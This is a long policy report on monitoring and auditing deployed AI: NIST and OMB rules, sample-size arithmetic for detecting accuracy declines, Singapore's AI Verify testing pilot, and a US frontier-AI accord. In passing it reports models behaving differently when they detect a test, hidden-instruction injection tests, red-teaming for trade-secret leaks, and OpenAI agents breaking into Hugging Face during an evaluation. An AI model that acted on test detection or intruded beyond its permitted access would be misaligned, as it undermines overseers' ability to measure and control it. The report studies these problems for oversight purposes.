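An algorithm can get worse after an audit, so someone has to keep measuring its performance between audits. Two US federal documents address this. A report that NIST published in March 2026 explains why monitoring is difficult but imposes no requirements. A memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) requires federal agencies to monitor their riskiest AI but lets them choose the method. Neither document specifies how many cases an agency has to check to detect a problem.

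### Three workshops and 87 papers

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report also known as AI 800-4, collects problems raised by people who monitor AI or study how to do it. NIST's testing centre held three online workshops in April and May 2025. Of the first two, one had 33 federal staff and the other had 26 outside experts, and 157 people attended the third. Altogether, the workshops included about 200 people from outside government and staff from more than ten agencies. The researchers also reviewed 87 papers, starting with 23 and finding the rest through citations, further searches and participants' suggestions.

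Two reviewers sorted the workshop quotations by type of monitoring and type of problem. They worked from notes because nobody recorded the workshops, and the report doesn't show how often the two agreed. The quotations are good evidence of what practitioners find hard, but weaker evidence of how common each problem is, because NIST chose many of the participants.

The report divides monitoring into six categories. The last column of this table gives an example of each for the benefits agency's sorting system.

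| Category | What it covers | Something the agency could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Share of sampled applications that reach the right team |
| Operations | Whether the service stays available and consistent | Minutes of downtime a month |
| Human factors | How people and the system work together | Share of wrong routings that clerks correct |
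| Security | Weaknesses to attack and misuse | Share of test documents with hidden instructions that change the routing |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws, standards and policies | Share of model changes that have the required test report |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Difference in waiting time for a first payment between groups of applicants |

Human factors came up more often in the workshops than in the papers, and security came up less often. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors, which would matter for the sorting system. If it makes 8,000 errors a month and clerks correct 90% of them, 800 applications stay with the wrong team. If the clerks come to trust the system and correct only 10%, 7,200 stay there, even though the system's accuracy hasn't changed.

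### What practitioners said was missing

One participant complained of "a lack of standards to monitor post-deployment monitoring against". Others didn't know what to measure, which tools anyone had vetted, or what to do once a monitor detected something odd. Participants were also unsure where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw, and the existing databases of AI incidents each use their own criteria. Practitioners had repeatedly asked for guidance on AI incidents, and in October 2026 the federal government published practices on them.

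A general standard would be hard to write because the right measure depends on how a system is used. A tool that summarises meetings and one that reads scans might use the same model but fail in different ways. Participants said that shared monitoring software was also hard to build because every team had its own metrics.

Developers and the organisations that use their models don't share information well. A developer often doesn't know what its customers do with a model unless those customers monitor it and report back. Providers will need the same kind of feedback for the EU's monitoring plans. Customers, in turn, know little about the model or its training data. Both sides have reasons to withhold information, including trade secrets, fear of lawsuits and promises of confidentiality to business customers. Some staff also use AI through personal accounts, which their employer can't see.

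Privacy limits what anyone can log. The times and details of someone's activity can identify them even without a name. An operator can instead summarise use in broad groups, but an auditor then can't examine the individual case that went wrong.

The cost of computing, staff and experts also leads some organisations to skip monitoring. One participant said that an organisation could take months to approve a simple field study.

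Rao and colleagues also report that some models seem to behave differently when they detect a test. An operator can partly avoid this problem by sampling from ordinary logs afterwards, because nothing marked those cases as tests when the system handled them.

AI 800-4 records these problems but sets no requirements, so nobody can comply with it or breach it. An auditor could use its six categories as a checklist of topics but would have to find the criteria elsewhere. Some participants were unsure how monitoring differed from an audit.

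### How many cases it takes to notice a decline

The sorting system's accuracy falls from 95% to 92% once a fifth of applications are handwritten. The agency can detect this drop by labeling a random sample, which means having people work out the right team for each application in it.

The agency must first decide how often it can tolerate being wrong. Testing at the 5% level means that, if accuracy is still 95%, one check in 20 will wrongly signal a change. A test with 80% power will catch a real fall to 92% four times out of five. The number of labelled cases needed is then roughly

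*n* = [(1.96 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) ÷ (*p*₀ − *p*₁)]²

Here *p*₀ is the old accuracy and *p*₁ is the new one. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, counting changes in either direction, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% power. For a fall from 0.95 to 0.92, the part in square brackets is about 21.8, and its square is about 480. In a sample of 480, the agency would expect 24 errors if nothing had changed and 38 if accuracy had fallen to 92%. It would raise the alarm at 34 errors.

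The table gives the result for other declines. The hours assume, as before, that two clerks each spend three minutes on an application.

| Fall in accuracy | Labelled cases needed | Clerks' time |
|---|---|---|
| 95% to 90% | 185 | 19 hours |
| 95% to 92% | 480 | 48 hours |
| 95% to 94% | 3,900 | 390 hours |
| 99% to 98% | 980 | 98 hours |
| 99.9% to 99.8% | 9,900 | 990 hours |

A doubling of the error rate is harder to detect in a more accurate system, because errors are rarer. In the last row, a sample of 480 cases would contain, on average, about half an error before the decline and one after it. The agency needs 9,900 cases to compare about 10 errors with about 20.

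These figures apply only if the old accuracy is known exactly. If the 95% is an estimate from a sample, the agency needs about 1,060 labelled cases from before the decline and another 1,060 from after it.

If the agency suspects that handwriting is causing errors, it can check far fewer forms by sampling handwritten ones separately. Just over 30 are enough to distinguish 80% accuracy from 95%. The agency can also count how many forms are handwritten without labelling any of them. A rising share is an early warning, but it won't help if the errors come from something nobody thought to count.

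### Why labels are scarce, and what automated graders add

The agency receives 100,000 outputs a month from the system, but it has correct answers only for as many as people have time to label. Rao and colleagues cite research finding that these labels are often late, expensive or unavailable for deployed systems. For example, a lender that uses a tool to predict whether applicants will repay a loan may wait years to learn if a prediction was right, and it never learns this for the applicants it rejected.

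User feedback is cheaper to collect but unrepresentative. Workshop participants said that people ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Clerks' corrections are a better source, but if clerks stop checking, the corrections stop too, and a monitor that relies on them will record fewer errors even if the system is making just as many.

An automated grader, often another language model, can check every application overnight. Suppose it flags 90% of the wrongly routed applications and wrongly flags 3% of the correctly routed ones. When the sorting system's true accuracy is 95%, the grader will measure about 92.7%. An agency that compared this with an earlier figure of 95% from human checks would see a decline that hadn't happened. If accuracy then really falls to 92%, the grader will measure about 90%. Both measurements are too low, but the drop between them is clear, and the grader can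 detect it with about 860 applications, fewer than arrive in a day.

A grader with the same weaknesses as the system is much more dangerous. Suppose the grader also reads handwriting badly and flags only 30% of the errors on handwritten forms. When true accuracy falls from 95% to 92%, the grader's figure will fall by only 0.2 points. The agency could check all 100,000 applications every month and still miss nearly the whole decline. Vadlamani and colleagues ask who audits an AI auditor.

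The agency can deal with this by having people label a random sample of the applications that the grader has checked, then correcting the overall figure by the average difference between the two sets of judgements. With the first grader, this takes about 290 human labels instead of 480. It also works for the grader that can't read handwriting, since the human labels reveal the errors it missed, but it saves less time.

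### Repeated checks and false alarms

If a system hasn't changed, each check at the 5% significance level has a one-in-20 chance of a false alarm. Over 12 monthly checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. With weekly checks, it is 93% over a year. About half of these alarms would point to a decline and the rest to an improvement. Similarly, a Chinese provider that keeps retaking a test will eventually pass by luck. Agency staff who investigate several false alarms may start to ignore the real ones.

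The agency can make each check stricter by dividing the 5% across 12 months. This keeps the yearly risk of a false alarm at about 5%, but the agency then needs about 810 labelled cases a month to keep the same power. Another remedy is to draw a second sample after every alarm and act only if both samples show a decline. The risk of a false alarm of decline then falls to well under 1% a year, but the agency will catch a real fall to 92% only 64% of the time in the first month. If the problem persists, the agency has another chance to catch it the next month. Factories use control charts that add up small deviations over time, which can detect a slow decline sooner than separate monthly tests.

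An auditor can use any of these rules if the agency chose one beforehand and kept every result. Otherwise, an operator could dismiss each bad month as chance. NIST's workshops didn't settle how often to check, and one participant asked whether "continuous" really means continuous.

### What federal agencies must do

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as memorandum M-25-21, sets binding rules for federal agencies. Its main safeguards apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect, among other things, people's rights, safety or access to services. The memorandum lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, such as diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects and deciding who gets benefits, but an agency can rebut the presumption in writing. A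 tool that recommends whether to grant a benefit would normally count as high-impact, while one that only sorts mail might not.

Before using high-impact AI, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review that assessment. An agency without access to the model can send it questions and observe the answers, or give test data to the vendor and get the results back. The second method is weaker because the vendor runs the test.

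After deployment, agencies must conduct testing and periodic human review "where feasible". This monitoring must be able to detect unforeseen circumstances and changes to the system, its data or the context of use. Agencies must also train operators, provide human oversight and, where appropriate, let people appeal and give feedback.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt these practices, and they must safely stop using any high-impact AI that doesn't comply. Small pilots, intelligence agencies and national security systems are exempt. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations.

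OMB's monitoring rule is incomplete as an audit criterion because it doesn't specify a metric, sample size, frequency or threshold. An agency that labels 20 cases a year could claim to comply, but it would have only about a 7% chance of noticing a fall in accuracy from 95% to 92%. OMB could have required each agency to state the smallest decline it wants to detect and show that its sample is large enough. A single number for every agency would make little sense, since the memorandum covers both medical tools and face recognition.

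Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies answer a multiple-choice question about whether there is a process for monitoring an AI system, but the question doesn't cover what that process has found.

### Compliance in 2026

Little public information exists on how federal agencies monitor AI systems after deployment. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that agencies reported 445 high-impact uses in their 2025 inventories, and that more than 85% of those already deployed lacked some of the required information on risk. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* found that agencies reported established monitoring for 40 of the 445 and monitoring in progress for 87, and gave no answer for the other 318. Some of those 318 were probably pilots or unfinished projects, for which no answer was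 required, so a missing answer is not necessarily a violation. The count of 40 relies on the agencies' own claims.

Some agencies added information around the April deadline. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply, and several did not respond (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) filled in the required fields for 90 deployed uses and moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them. NASA said its only high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory listed the monitoring protocols as unfinished. The Department of Homeland Security, which uses a face recognition app called Mobile Fortify in law enforcement, had published no update. The department was operating under a partial government shutdown, though agencies had been working on similar rules since March 2024.

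Other agencies decided that systems they had labeled high-impact no longer were. The Department of Energy did this with two Copilot tools at a national laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records system. Across the government, agencies had classified 110 uses as presumed high-impact but not high-impact in practice, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Many agencies argued that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. New York City's law on hiring tools has the same weakness of leaving room for this argument. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policy, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to determine whether AI was part of the decision process at all.

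The best evidence comes from inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal departments. In June 2026, VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* examined two chatbots, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, that the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had not classified as high-impact. The department's leaders compared them to search engines and stressed that users were responsible. But 79 of 135 prompts that staff had shared on an internal site were clinical. The department did not centrally evaluate the prompts or the answers, and it had no AI-specific way to report safety problems with AI-generated documentation. It had classified as high-impact a different tool that writes notes of medical appointments. Clinicians could therefore use AI for patients' records with or without the extra safeguards for high-impact systems, depending on which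 tool they used.

*Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026), a report by the Department of Agriculture's inspector general, found that cybersecurity and governance controls were incomplete. The news site MeriTalk reported that the department had also missed the April deadline for the minimum practices. Neither inspection seems to have measured the AI's accuracy, but both produced findings that the departments' own inventories would not have revealed.

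Monitoring is also harder when an agency buys its AI from a vendor. In a review of how federal agencies acquire AI, GAO described monitoring performance as a long-standing problem in government purchasing and noted concerns that AI models may degrade over time. M-25-21 only encourages agencies to consider contract terms on monitoring. Without such terms, an agency may have to rely on the vendor to share logs voluntarily.

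### Medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has more control over AI in medical devices than OMB has over AI in agencies, because makers of many devices need the FDA's permission to sell them. A later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs another review, which is slow for software that improves every few months.

Since December 2022, the law has let manufacturers get some changes approved in advance through a "predetermined change control plan". The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. Suppose a company sells software that detects strokes on brain scans and wants to retrain it for new scanners. In its plan, the company might commit to testing each new version on 1,000 scans from five hospitals and releasing it only if it finds at least 90% of the strokes.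 Once the plan is approved, the company doesn't need to ask again before releasing a version that passes, but it can't use the plan to release one that fails or one that also detects tumours.

Such a plan can come close to an auditable criterion because it defines what is tested, how it is tested and the threshold it must meet. The manufacturer proposes the threshold, but the FDA reviews it before any results are in, which is an advantage over letting a provider choose its own. However, the plan covers only changes that the manufacturer makes to the software, and software can also get worse without such changes.

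The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) lists causes of changes in AI medical devices' performance, such as new clinical practices, different patients and changes in the incoming data. It notes that developers test many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict performance in changing conditions. The FDA asked manufacturers and hospitals which measures they use, where they get their data, and what prompts them to investigate further. The request was for discussion only and set no requirements. *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, a summary by the law firm Fenwick, describes a broader shift at the FDA towards overseeing devices throughout their life, including by continuous monitoring.

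Manufacturers already have to report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have contributed to, generally within 30 days. These reports are useful when a device visibly fails, but they are less likely to reveal a gradual decline in performance. A doctor who misses a stroke after the software missed it may not connect the two errors.

Measuring a decline in the software's performance directly takes many patients. To notice that the software now finds 92% of strokes instead of 95%, a hospital needs about 480 patients who had a stroke. If 2% of scans show a stroke, the hospital needs 24,000 scans, and someone has to find out what happened to the patients the software cleared. A hospital that does 12,000 scans a year would need two years. Twenty such hospitals could pool their data and notice a general decline in about five weeks, but the combined figure might hide a serious problem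 at one hospital that had just bought a new scanner.

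## Singapore and the United States: drafting standards with researchers and testers

US agencies have to monitor their AI without an agreed standard, and a formal committee usually takes about three years to write one. Singapore and the United States are both trying to shorten the wait by preparing technical material before a committee takes over. Singapore's government had companies test applications that were mostly already in use, then turned the companies' experience into guidance. In the United States, NIST staff write a first draft based on public comments.

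### AI Verify and the 2025 pilot

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecoms and media and promotes the digital industry, released the AI Verify testing framework in 2022. The framework is a checklist of processes under 11 governance principles. It comes with a software toolkit that tests conventional prediction models for properties such as fairness and robustness. One checklist item recommends that organisations "carry out regular tests to evaluate for safety and possible harms". Even if a company tests every quarter, two auditors could disagree about whether it runs the right tests.

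IMDA's non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, later added Moonshot, an open-source toolkit for testing language models. IMDA extended the checklist to generative AI in 2025 and published a table matching it to NIST's risk framework, so that companies in both countries can reuse their work.

The Global AI Assurance Pilot ran from February to May 2025. Seventeen organisations, including banks, a hospital and an airport, each had an outside specialist run technical tests on a generative AI application. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) counts 16 specialist firms, one of which only gave advice. Two applications had two testers each. The tester could not be the organisation that built or ran the application, and had to test the whole application, not just the language model inside it.

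IMDA and the foundation did not ask to see the results, so the government learned how companies test but not how often their applications fail. Not asking probably made it easier to recruit banks and hospitals.

Each organisation being tested chose the risks that mattered most to it, and could leave out a risk it would rather not know about. The most common choices were inaccurate or incomplete answers (15 applications), breaches of rules specific to the use (nine) and unsafe content (nine). Some testers narrowed down a long published list of risks, which is easier to defend to a regulator. Others began by asking what could hurt the people affected, which was faster.

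The testers used four kinds of test, often in combination.

| Kind of test | Applications | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated unusual cases | 10 | Guardrails AI invented types of passenger and generated their questions for Changi Airport's chatbot |
| Data specific to the application | 9 | SoftServe used old medical reports from Changi General Hospital |
| Red teaming (deliberate attacks) | 7 | Vulcan tried to make a manufacturer's chatbot reveal trade secrets |
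| Standard benchmarks | 5 | AIDX checked a public health chatbot for unsafe content |

Benchmarks came last because no public set of questions covers a bank's internal rules. But some existing measures were still usable. For example, the tester of a tool that screens job candidates calculated impact ratios by sex, by race and by both together, as New York City's law prescribes.

Other measures turned out to be ambiguous. Testers often score a summary for "faithfulness" to its source, which can mean either that the source supports each statement or only that it doesn't contradict it. Suppose a summary makes 100 statements, of which the source supports 90, contradicts three and doesn't mention seven. The summary scores 90% by the first definition and 97% by the second. If the pass mark were 95%, two testers using different definitions would reach opposite findings.

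### Test data, interim checks and automated graders

Thirteen of the 17 pairs had trouble finding suitable test data. Old records often lacked correct answers or contained personal details, and new applications had few records. Some testers generated data instead. Verify AI, for example, had a language model write test questions for a road safety chatbot, based on the document the chatbot uses to answer questions. This method is quick, but it may produce mostly questions that the document answers well, while real drivers will also ask about things it doesn't cover.

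Most tests used only a few hundred cases, which is too few to find rare failures. In a guest article in the foundation's report, a co-founder of Guardrails AI wrote that catching a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence takes about 10,000 prompts, but the correct number is about 92,000. At that failure rate, a test of 10,000 prompts has only a 63% chance of producing even one failure, and a test of 300 has a 3% chance.

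The foundation also recommends testing inside the application. Many applications work in steps, such as finding documents, extracting facts and writing an answer, and a test of the final answer can't show which step went wrong. But in four of the 17 cases, testers complained that the application didn't give them detailed enough records of its intermediate steps. Developers can add such records with fairly little effort while they build an application, so the records are a good subject for a standard.

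Language models graded the outputs of 13 or 14 applications, and people reviewed about as many (the foundation's table and text swap the two numbers). One weakness of automated grading is that a general quality score for a summary may weight every fact equally. If a summary of a bowel examination gets nine facts right and the number of polyps wrong, it might score 90% and still be useless to the doctor. The foundation advises having experts check a sample of the grader's decisions and using simple rules instead of a language model where possible.

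### Changi General Hospital and SoftServe

The most instructive pairing tested an application that summarises colonoscopy reports (on camera examinations of the bowel) together with laboratory reports on the tissue removed. A language model extracts eight facts, such as the number and size of polyps, and recommends follow-up according to American guidelines. The hospital hoped eventually to use the summaries without a person checking each one. It had an automated quality score from an open-source tool but didn't know whether the score matched its doctors' judgements.

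AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) describes how the consulting firm SoftServe added several narrower tests to that single score and compared the two approaches. The hospital supplied about 100 anonymised pairs of old reports, for which its staff and medical experts had recorded the correct facts and recommendations. SoftServe also turned the guidelines into a computer program, so that the same facts would always lead to the same recommendation.

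| Test | What SoftServe compared |
|---|---|
| A | The facts the application extracted, with the experts' facts |
| B | The application's recommendation, with the experts' recommendation |
| C | The extracted facts with one another (if there are no growths, there can't be a largest one) |
| D | The application's recommendation, with what the guidelines imply |
| E | The experts' own answers with one another (planned but not run) |

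These tests are close to auditable criteria. Anyone with the same 100 answers and the same program should get the same result, without using a language model as a grader. The tests also revealed errors that a single score can hide. In some cases, the application extracted a fact wrongly but still made the right recommendation. For example, a guideline might call for an early repeat examination if a patient has either one large polyp or many small ones. An application that miscounts the small polyps will still give the right advice to a patient who also has a large one, but the wrong advice to a patient who doesn't.

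SoftServe found that extracting facts one at a time seemed significantly more accurate than asking for all of them at once. This could matter because errors add up. If each of eight facts is right 98% of the time and errors are independent, only 85% of summaries will have all eight right.

The exercise took about 30 hours of staff time, and it had some weaknesses. The hospital changed its instructions to the model to get the facts in a fixed format, so SoftServe tested a slightly different version from the one doctors had been using. The program left out some unusual cases in the guidelines. Because nobody ran test E, a mistake in the experts' answers could count against the application.

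The sample was also small. If the application had given the right recommendation in 95 of 100 cases, its true accuracy could plausibly be from 89% to 98%. With 950 right out of 1,000, the range would be 93% to 96%. The case study suggests that validating the application for real use would take about 1,000 examples. The actual scores are confidential and the case study gives no pass mark, so another hospital can copy the method but can't tell whether the application was good enough.

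### From the pilot to an international proposal

The pilot informed IMDA's voluntary guidelines for testing applications built on large language models (LLMs), the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). The 2025 draft covered four risks: made-up answers, undesirable content, leaks of sensitive data and attacks through malicious prompts. Version 1.0 added a fifth risk, biased decisions, after workshops, advice from two government technology agencies and comments from more than 60 companies. Under the guidelines, organisations identify risks and set thresholds, then test the application's outputs and components and compare the results with the thresholds.

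IMDA says no single baseline could apply to every application, because a medical tool needs to be more accurate than a chatbot for customer enquiries. Each organisation therefore sets its own pass mark. IMDA recommends some shared benchmarks, but several, including those on Singapore's law and general facts, were still in development when it published the kit. It recommends none for biased decisions or data leaks, because those tests depend too much on the application.

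A permanent scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, has continued the pairings since July 2025. OECD.AI's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) says that each test lasts up to three months, ends in a published case study or report, and gives the company no regulatory approval. An application must also add something new to what IMDA and the foundation know. AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) reports 30 tested applications by May 2026. That figure probably includes the pilot's 17, since the newest group had 13. Changi General Hospital returned with a chatbot that helps junior doctors look up treatment guidelines and medicine doses.

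The government has also begun to check the testers. Through its *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, the AI Verify Foundation assesses a testing firm's finances, track record and capacity, and checks its technical skills against guidelines such as the Starter Kit. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months. The foundation has since announced the first accredited firms. It warns buyers that a test covers only the agreed risks and the application as it was when tested, and that accrediting a tester doesn't certify any AI system as safe.

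This accreditation is more relevant to buyers than the UK's certificates for management systems, because the accredited firms test the AI itself. But the foundation also introduces the firms to customers and wants the industry to grow, so it is less independent of the firms it judges than an ordinary accreditation body would be.

In April 2026, Singapore took its testing methods to the joint AI committee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. The proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8 would standardise how testers run benchmarks and red teaming on generative AI. According to IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), the proposed standard builds on AI Verify, the Starter Kit and the sandbox, and should make results easier to reproduce and compare. The law firm Rajah & Tann lists it as an early-stage technical specification in *Singapore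 Puts Forward New International Standard of Testing for Generative AI Systems*. It doesn't appear to have been published by early December 2026, and other countries can still change it substantially.

### NIST's zero drafts

NIST announced its "zero drafts" project in March 2025. People who work with AI standards had repeatedly told the agency that they needed standards quickly and that too few kinds of experts help write them. These aims conflict, because a committee with more viewpoints usually takes longer to agree. NIST's solution is to collect the viewpoints before giving the committee a nearly complete text.

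NIST first proposes topics and asks which ones matter most. For each topic it selects, it publishes an outline, takes comments, writes a full draft, revises it after more comments and submits it to a standards body as a proposal. NIST intends to send these proposals to INCITS/AI, an industry-led committee that represents the United States in the international committee to which Singapore took its own proposal. INCITS/AI's members may rewrite or decline the text.

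NIST proposed four topics and chose two, documentation and testing. It set aside the other two, which were a map of AI concepts and system designs, and technical measures such as watermarks against the risks of synthetic content. The testing draft is meant to give organisations a general framework for setting their own requirements and choosing tests, without prescribing particular methods.

The documentation draft has become narrower. NIST originally described the topic as the characteristics of systems and data, for transparency among the organisations involved. By September 2025, NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025) covered only datasets and models. The first full draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), came out in July 2026 and covers only documents meant for the public.

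Commenters disagreed about this direction. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), a business lobby, wrote that public-facing documentation in particular could benefit from more standardisation, and the next draft focused on it. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, objected to leaving out whole systems. CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* summarises the group's argument that many of the most significant risks come from the way components interact. The group pointed to existing research on how to document systems and asked NIST to at least commit to future work on it. The 2026 draft still covers only models and datasets. NIST says it adjusted its topics partly to avoid overlap with other standards projects, so the comments were probably not the only influence.

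The objection is strong from an auditor's point of view. If a benefits agency's scanner crops every second page, even perfect documentation of the model and its training data won't reveal the fault. Public documents will also omit much of what a supplier could tell a buyer or auditor in confidence. The templates should still help with the simpler task of checking what a supplier has documented. They list fields that a document should or could contain, so two auditors can easily agree on whether the supplier has filled them in, though not on whether the entries are true.

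Neither draft seems to have reached a standards body by early December 2026. Comments on the documentation draft closed on 16 September, and NIST described the next revision as "possibly final". The testing topic still had only an outline at the end of July. In August, NIST published its TEVV-Athlon framework, which covers much the same subject, for a separate round of comments.

Singapore published version 1.0 of its guidelines 11 months after starting its pilot, while NIST took 16 months to publish one full draft. But IMDA didn't need anyone else's agreement to publish. Its international proposal must now go through the same slow process that NIST's drafts were designed to speed up, and it's too early to say which country's preparation will save more time.

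### The consortium and the draft on uplift

Anyone can email comments on a zero draft, and the comments become part of the public record. NIST also collects views through listening sessions that outside groups organise, a working group of federal agencies, and its AI consortium, according to NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape*. The consortium's six task groups bring outside organisations into NIST's measurement work. Outsiders will probably find it harder to trace how a consortium discussion changed a draft than to trace a written comment.

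NIST also uses public comments for its own guidance, including SP 2400-801, the draft on uplift that its testing centre published on 24 November 2026. The agency will need researchers' help with uplift studies because they require many participants.

Suppose 30% of people can complete a laboratory planning task unaided and researchers want to know whether an AI model raises this to 45%. If they randomly assign people to work with or without the model, they need about 160 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To detect a rise to 35%, they need almost 1,400 in each. By the time they have recruited that many people, the developer may have replaced the model, and participants may have become better at using AI in general. A requirement that sets the task, the participants and the sample size for every such study would be hard to write today.

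### Why researchers take part or stay away

If a standards committee meets for two hours every fortnight and each meeting needs two hours of reading, a three-year project takes each member about 310 hours, or nearly eight working weeks. A large company can treat this as part of an employee's job, but a university researcher usually has to fit it around teaching and papers, often without pay, and may have moved to another post before the committee finishes.

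Researchers get little academic credit for helping to draft standards. International standards normally don't name the people who wrote them, and a hiring committee will probably value a conference paper more. NIST says it may acknowledge significant contributions in its final documents, though this is not the same as authorship.

Restricted access to drafts also deters researchers. Committee drafts normally circulate only among members, so a researcher who finds a flaw may be unable to quote the passage in a paper. NIST's zero drafts are free, and researchers can criticise them openly. This may be the project's greatest attraction for academics, but it lasts only until NIST hands the text to the committee. After that, anyone who wants to defend a sentence must be on the committee or know someone who is.

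Researchers still have good reasons to take part. A paper on sampling may reach a few hundred readers, while a clause in a standard based on it could change how every supplier tests its products. Researchers also need access to AI in real use, which companies rarely give them. NIST showed with its workshops on monitoring that short events take less effort than committee work. The EU pays some consumer and trade union groups to work on standards, and governments could do the same for universities.

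Singapore's pilot avoided several of these problems by working mainly with commercial testers. Most pairs needed only 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, and the testers gained publicity and possible customers. The foundation explicitly based the pilot on practitioners' experience rather than new academic research, although IMDA later reviewed recent research for the Starter Kit. But some commercial testers had their own reasons for not revealing much about their methods, particularly for attacks, and a standard can't require a test that only one company knows how to run.

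Many findings are also too new to put in a requirement. A researcher may know that one way of wording questions made last year's models unreliable, but not whether it will affect next year's models the same way. Committees normally review international standards only every five years, so a careful researcher may prefer to wait for more evidence. The rest of the committee then writes the clause without that researcher's advice.

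### Whether to standardise now or wait

Participants in Singapore's pilot wanted standards soon. AI Verify Foundation's *What’s next?* sums up the aim as "same system, two testers = same outcome". Yifan Jia of the testing firm AIDX asked for standard ways to assess accuracy and safety so that results from different vendors would be comparable. Testing firms have a commercial interest in a standard because it would bring them customers, but they also know how much results currently depend on each tester's choices.

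Those who would rather wait to set standards can argue that the science is still immature. NIST wrote in January 2026, when it published its draft guidance on benchmarks, that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations were "only beginning to emerge". The agency has also sorted possible subjects for AI standards by how ready they are.

| NIST's assessment | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Urgent and ready | Terminology, testing methods and metrics, security and privacy, transparency between organisations |
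| Needs more scientific work or maturity | Conformity assessment, test datasets, energy use |
| Needs significant foundational work | Interpretability, explainability, design of human-AI decision-making |

NIST puts conformity assessment in the middle group, yet the UK already accredits certifiers of AI management systems and Singapore accredits testers. Either those countries are moving too soon or NIST is too cautious. Participants in the pilot also found that the metrics in the top group are hard to use without the test datasets in the middle one.

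The best argument for issuing standards early is that audits are happening anyway. Without a standard, each auditor invents a method, and nobody can compare the results. Using a standard also exposes flaws that a committee might never think of. For example, researchers learned how badly missing data could distort New York's impact ratios because auditors had started publishing those ratios.

Some bad criteria are hard to remove, which is a reason to delay setting standards. New York's rules appear unchanged since 2023, although their problems are well documented. Companies build products and departments around a requirement and then have a reason to defend it. An early standard can also make an error official. If a committee had copied the pilot report's figure of 10,000 prompts, auditors might now be treating a 63% chance of finding a failure as near certainty.

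There is little evidence on whether earlier standards turn out better or worse. Lane's *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards* (2026), published by NIST, proposes a way to study such questions, but collecting results will take years.

Standards bodies could resolve much of the disagreement by treating different parts of a test separately. A committee could decide now which definition of faithfulness testers should use, because that choice doesn't depend on new research. It could also require testers to record the version they tested, the prompts, the grader's instructions and the number of cases. These records would remain useful even if researchers later found a better measure, since another tester could rescore the old outputs. Fixed sample sizes for uplift studies, or a general rule for when an automated grader can replace a doctor, seem much more likely to be wrong.

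Singapore's choice of a technical specification makes sense because ISO and IEC use this type of document for subjects that are still developing, and review it after three years instead of five. Three years is still a long time in AI, but a specification that mainly covers how to run and record a test could outlast several generations of models.

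## United States: outside auditors for frontier AI developers

On 29 September 2026, six large American companies committed to outside audits of their frontier AI in an agreement with President Trump, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In December, they promised to hire the auditors by the end of 2026. The auditors are supposed to examine how well each company controls its own models, in training and in use.

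### Four commitments on one page

The signatories are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The accord has two pages, one of them for signatures, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company committed to set up:

- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they do what the developer intends) in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop models from hacking into systems
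- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and the company fixes any problems
- assessments by an independent external auditor or evaluator of whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended"
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure the company acts on them

The words about hacking are there because Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed that their models got into outside systems during tests. In the best-known case, OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

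Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. There is no penalty for breaking it, and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. The commitments may still carry a little legal weight, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, which could include a company that lied publicly about its audits. The signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time, according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

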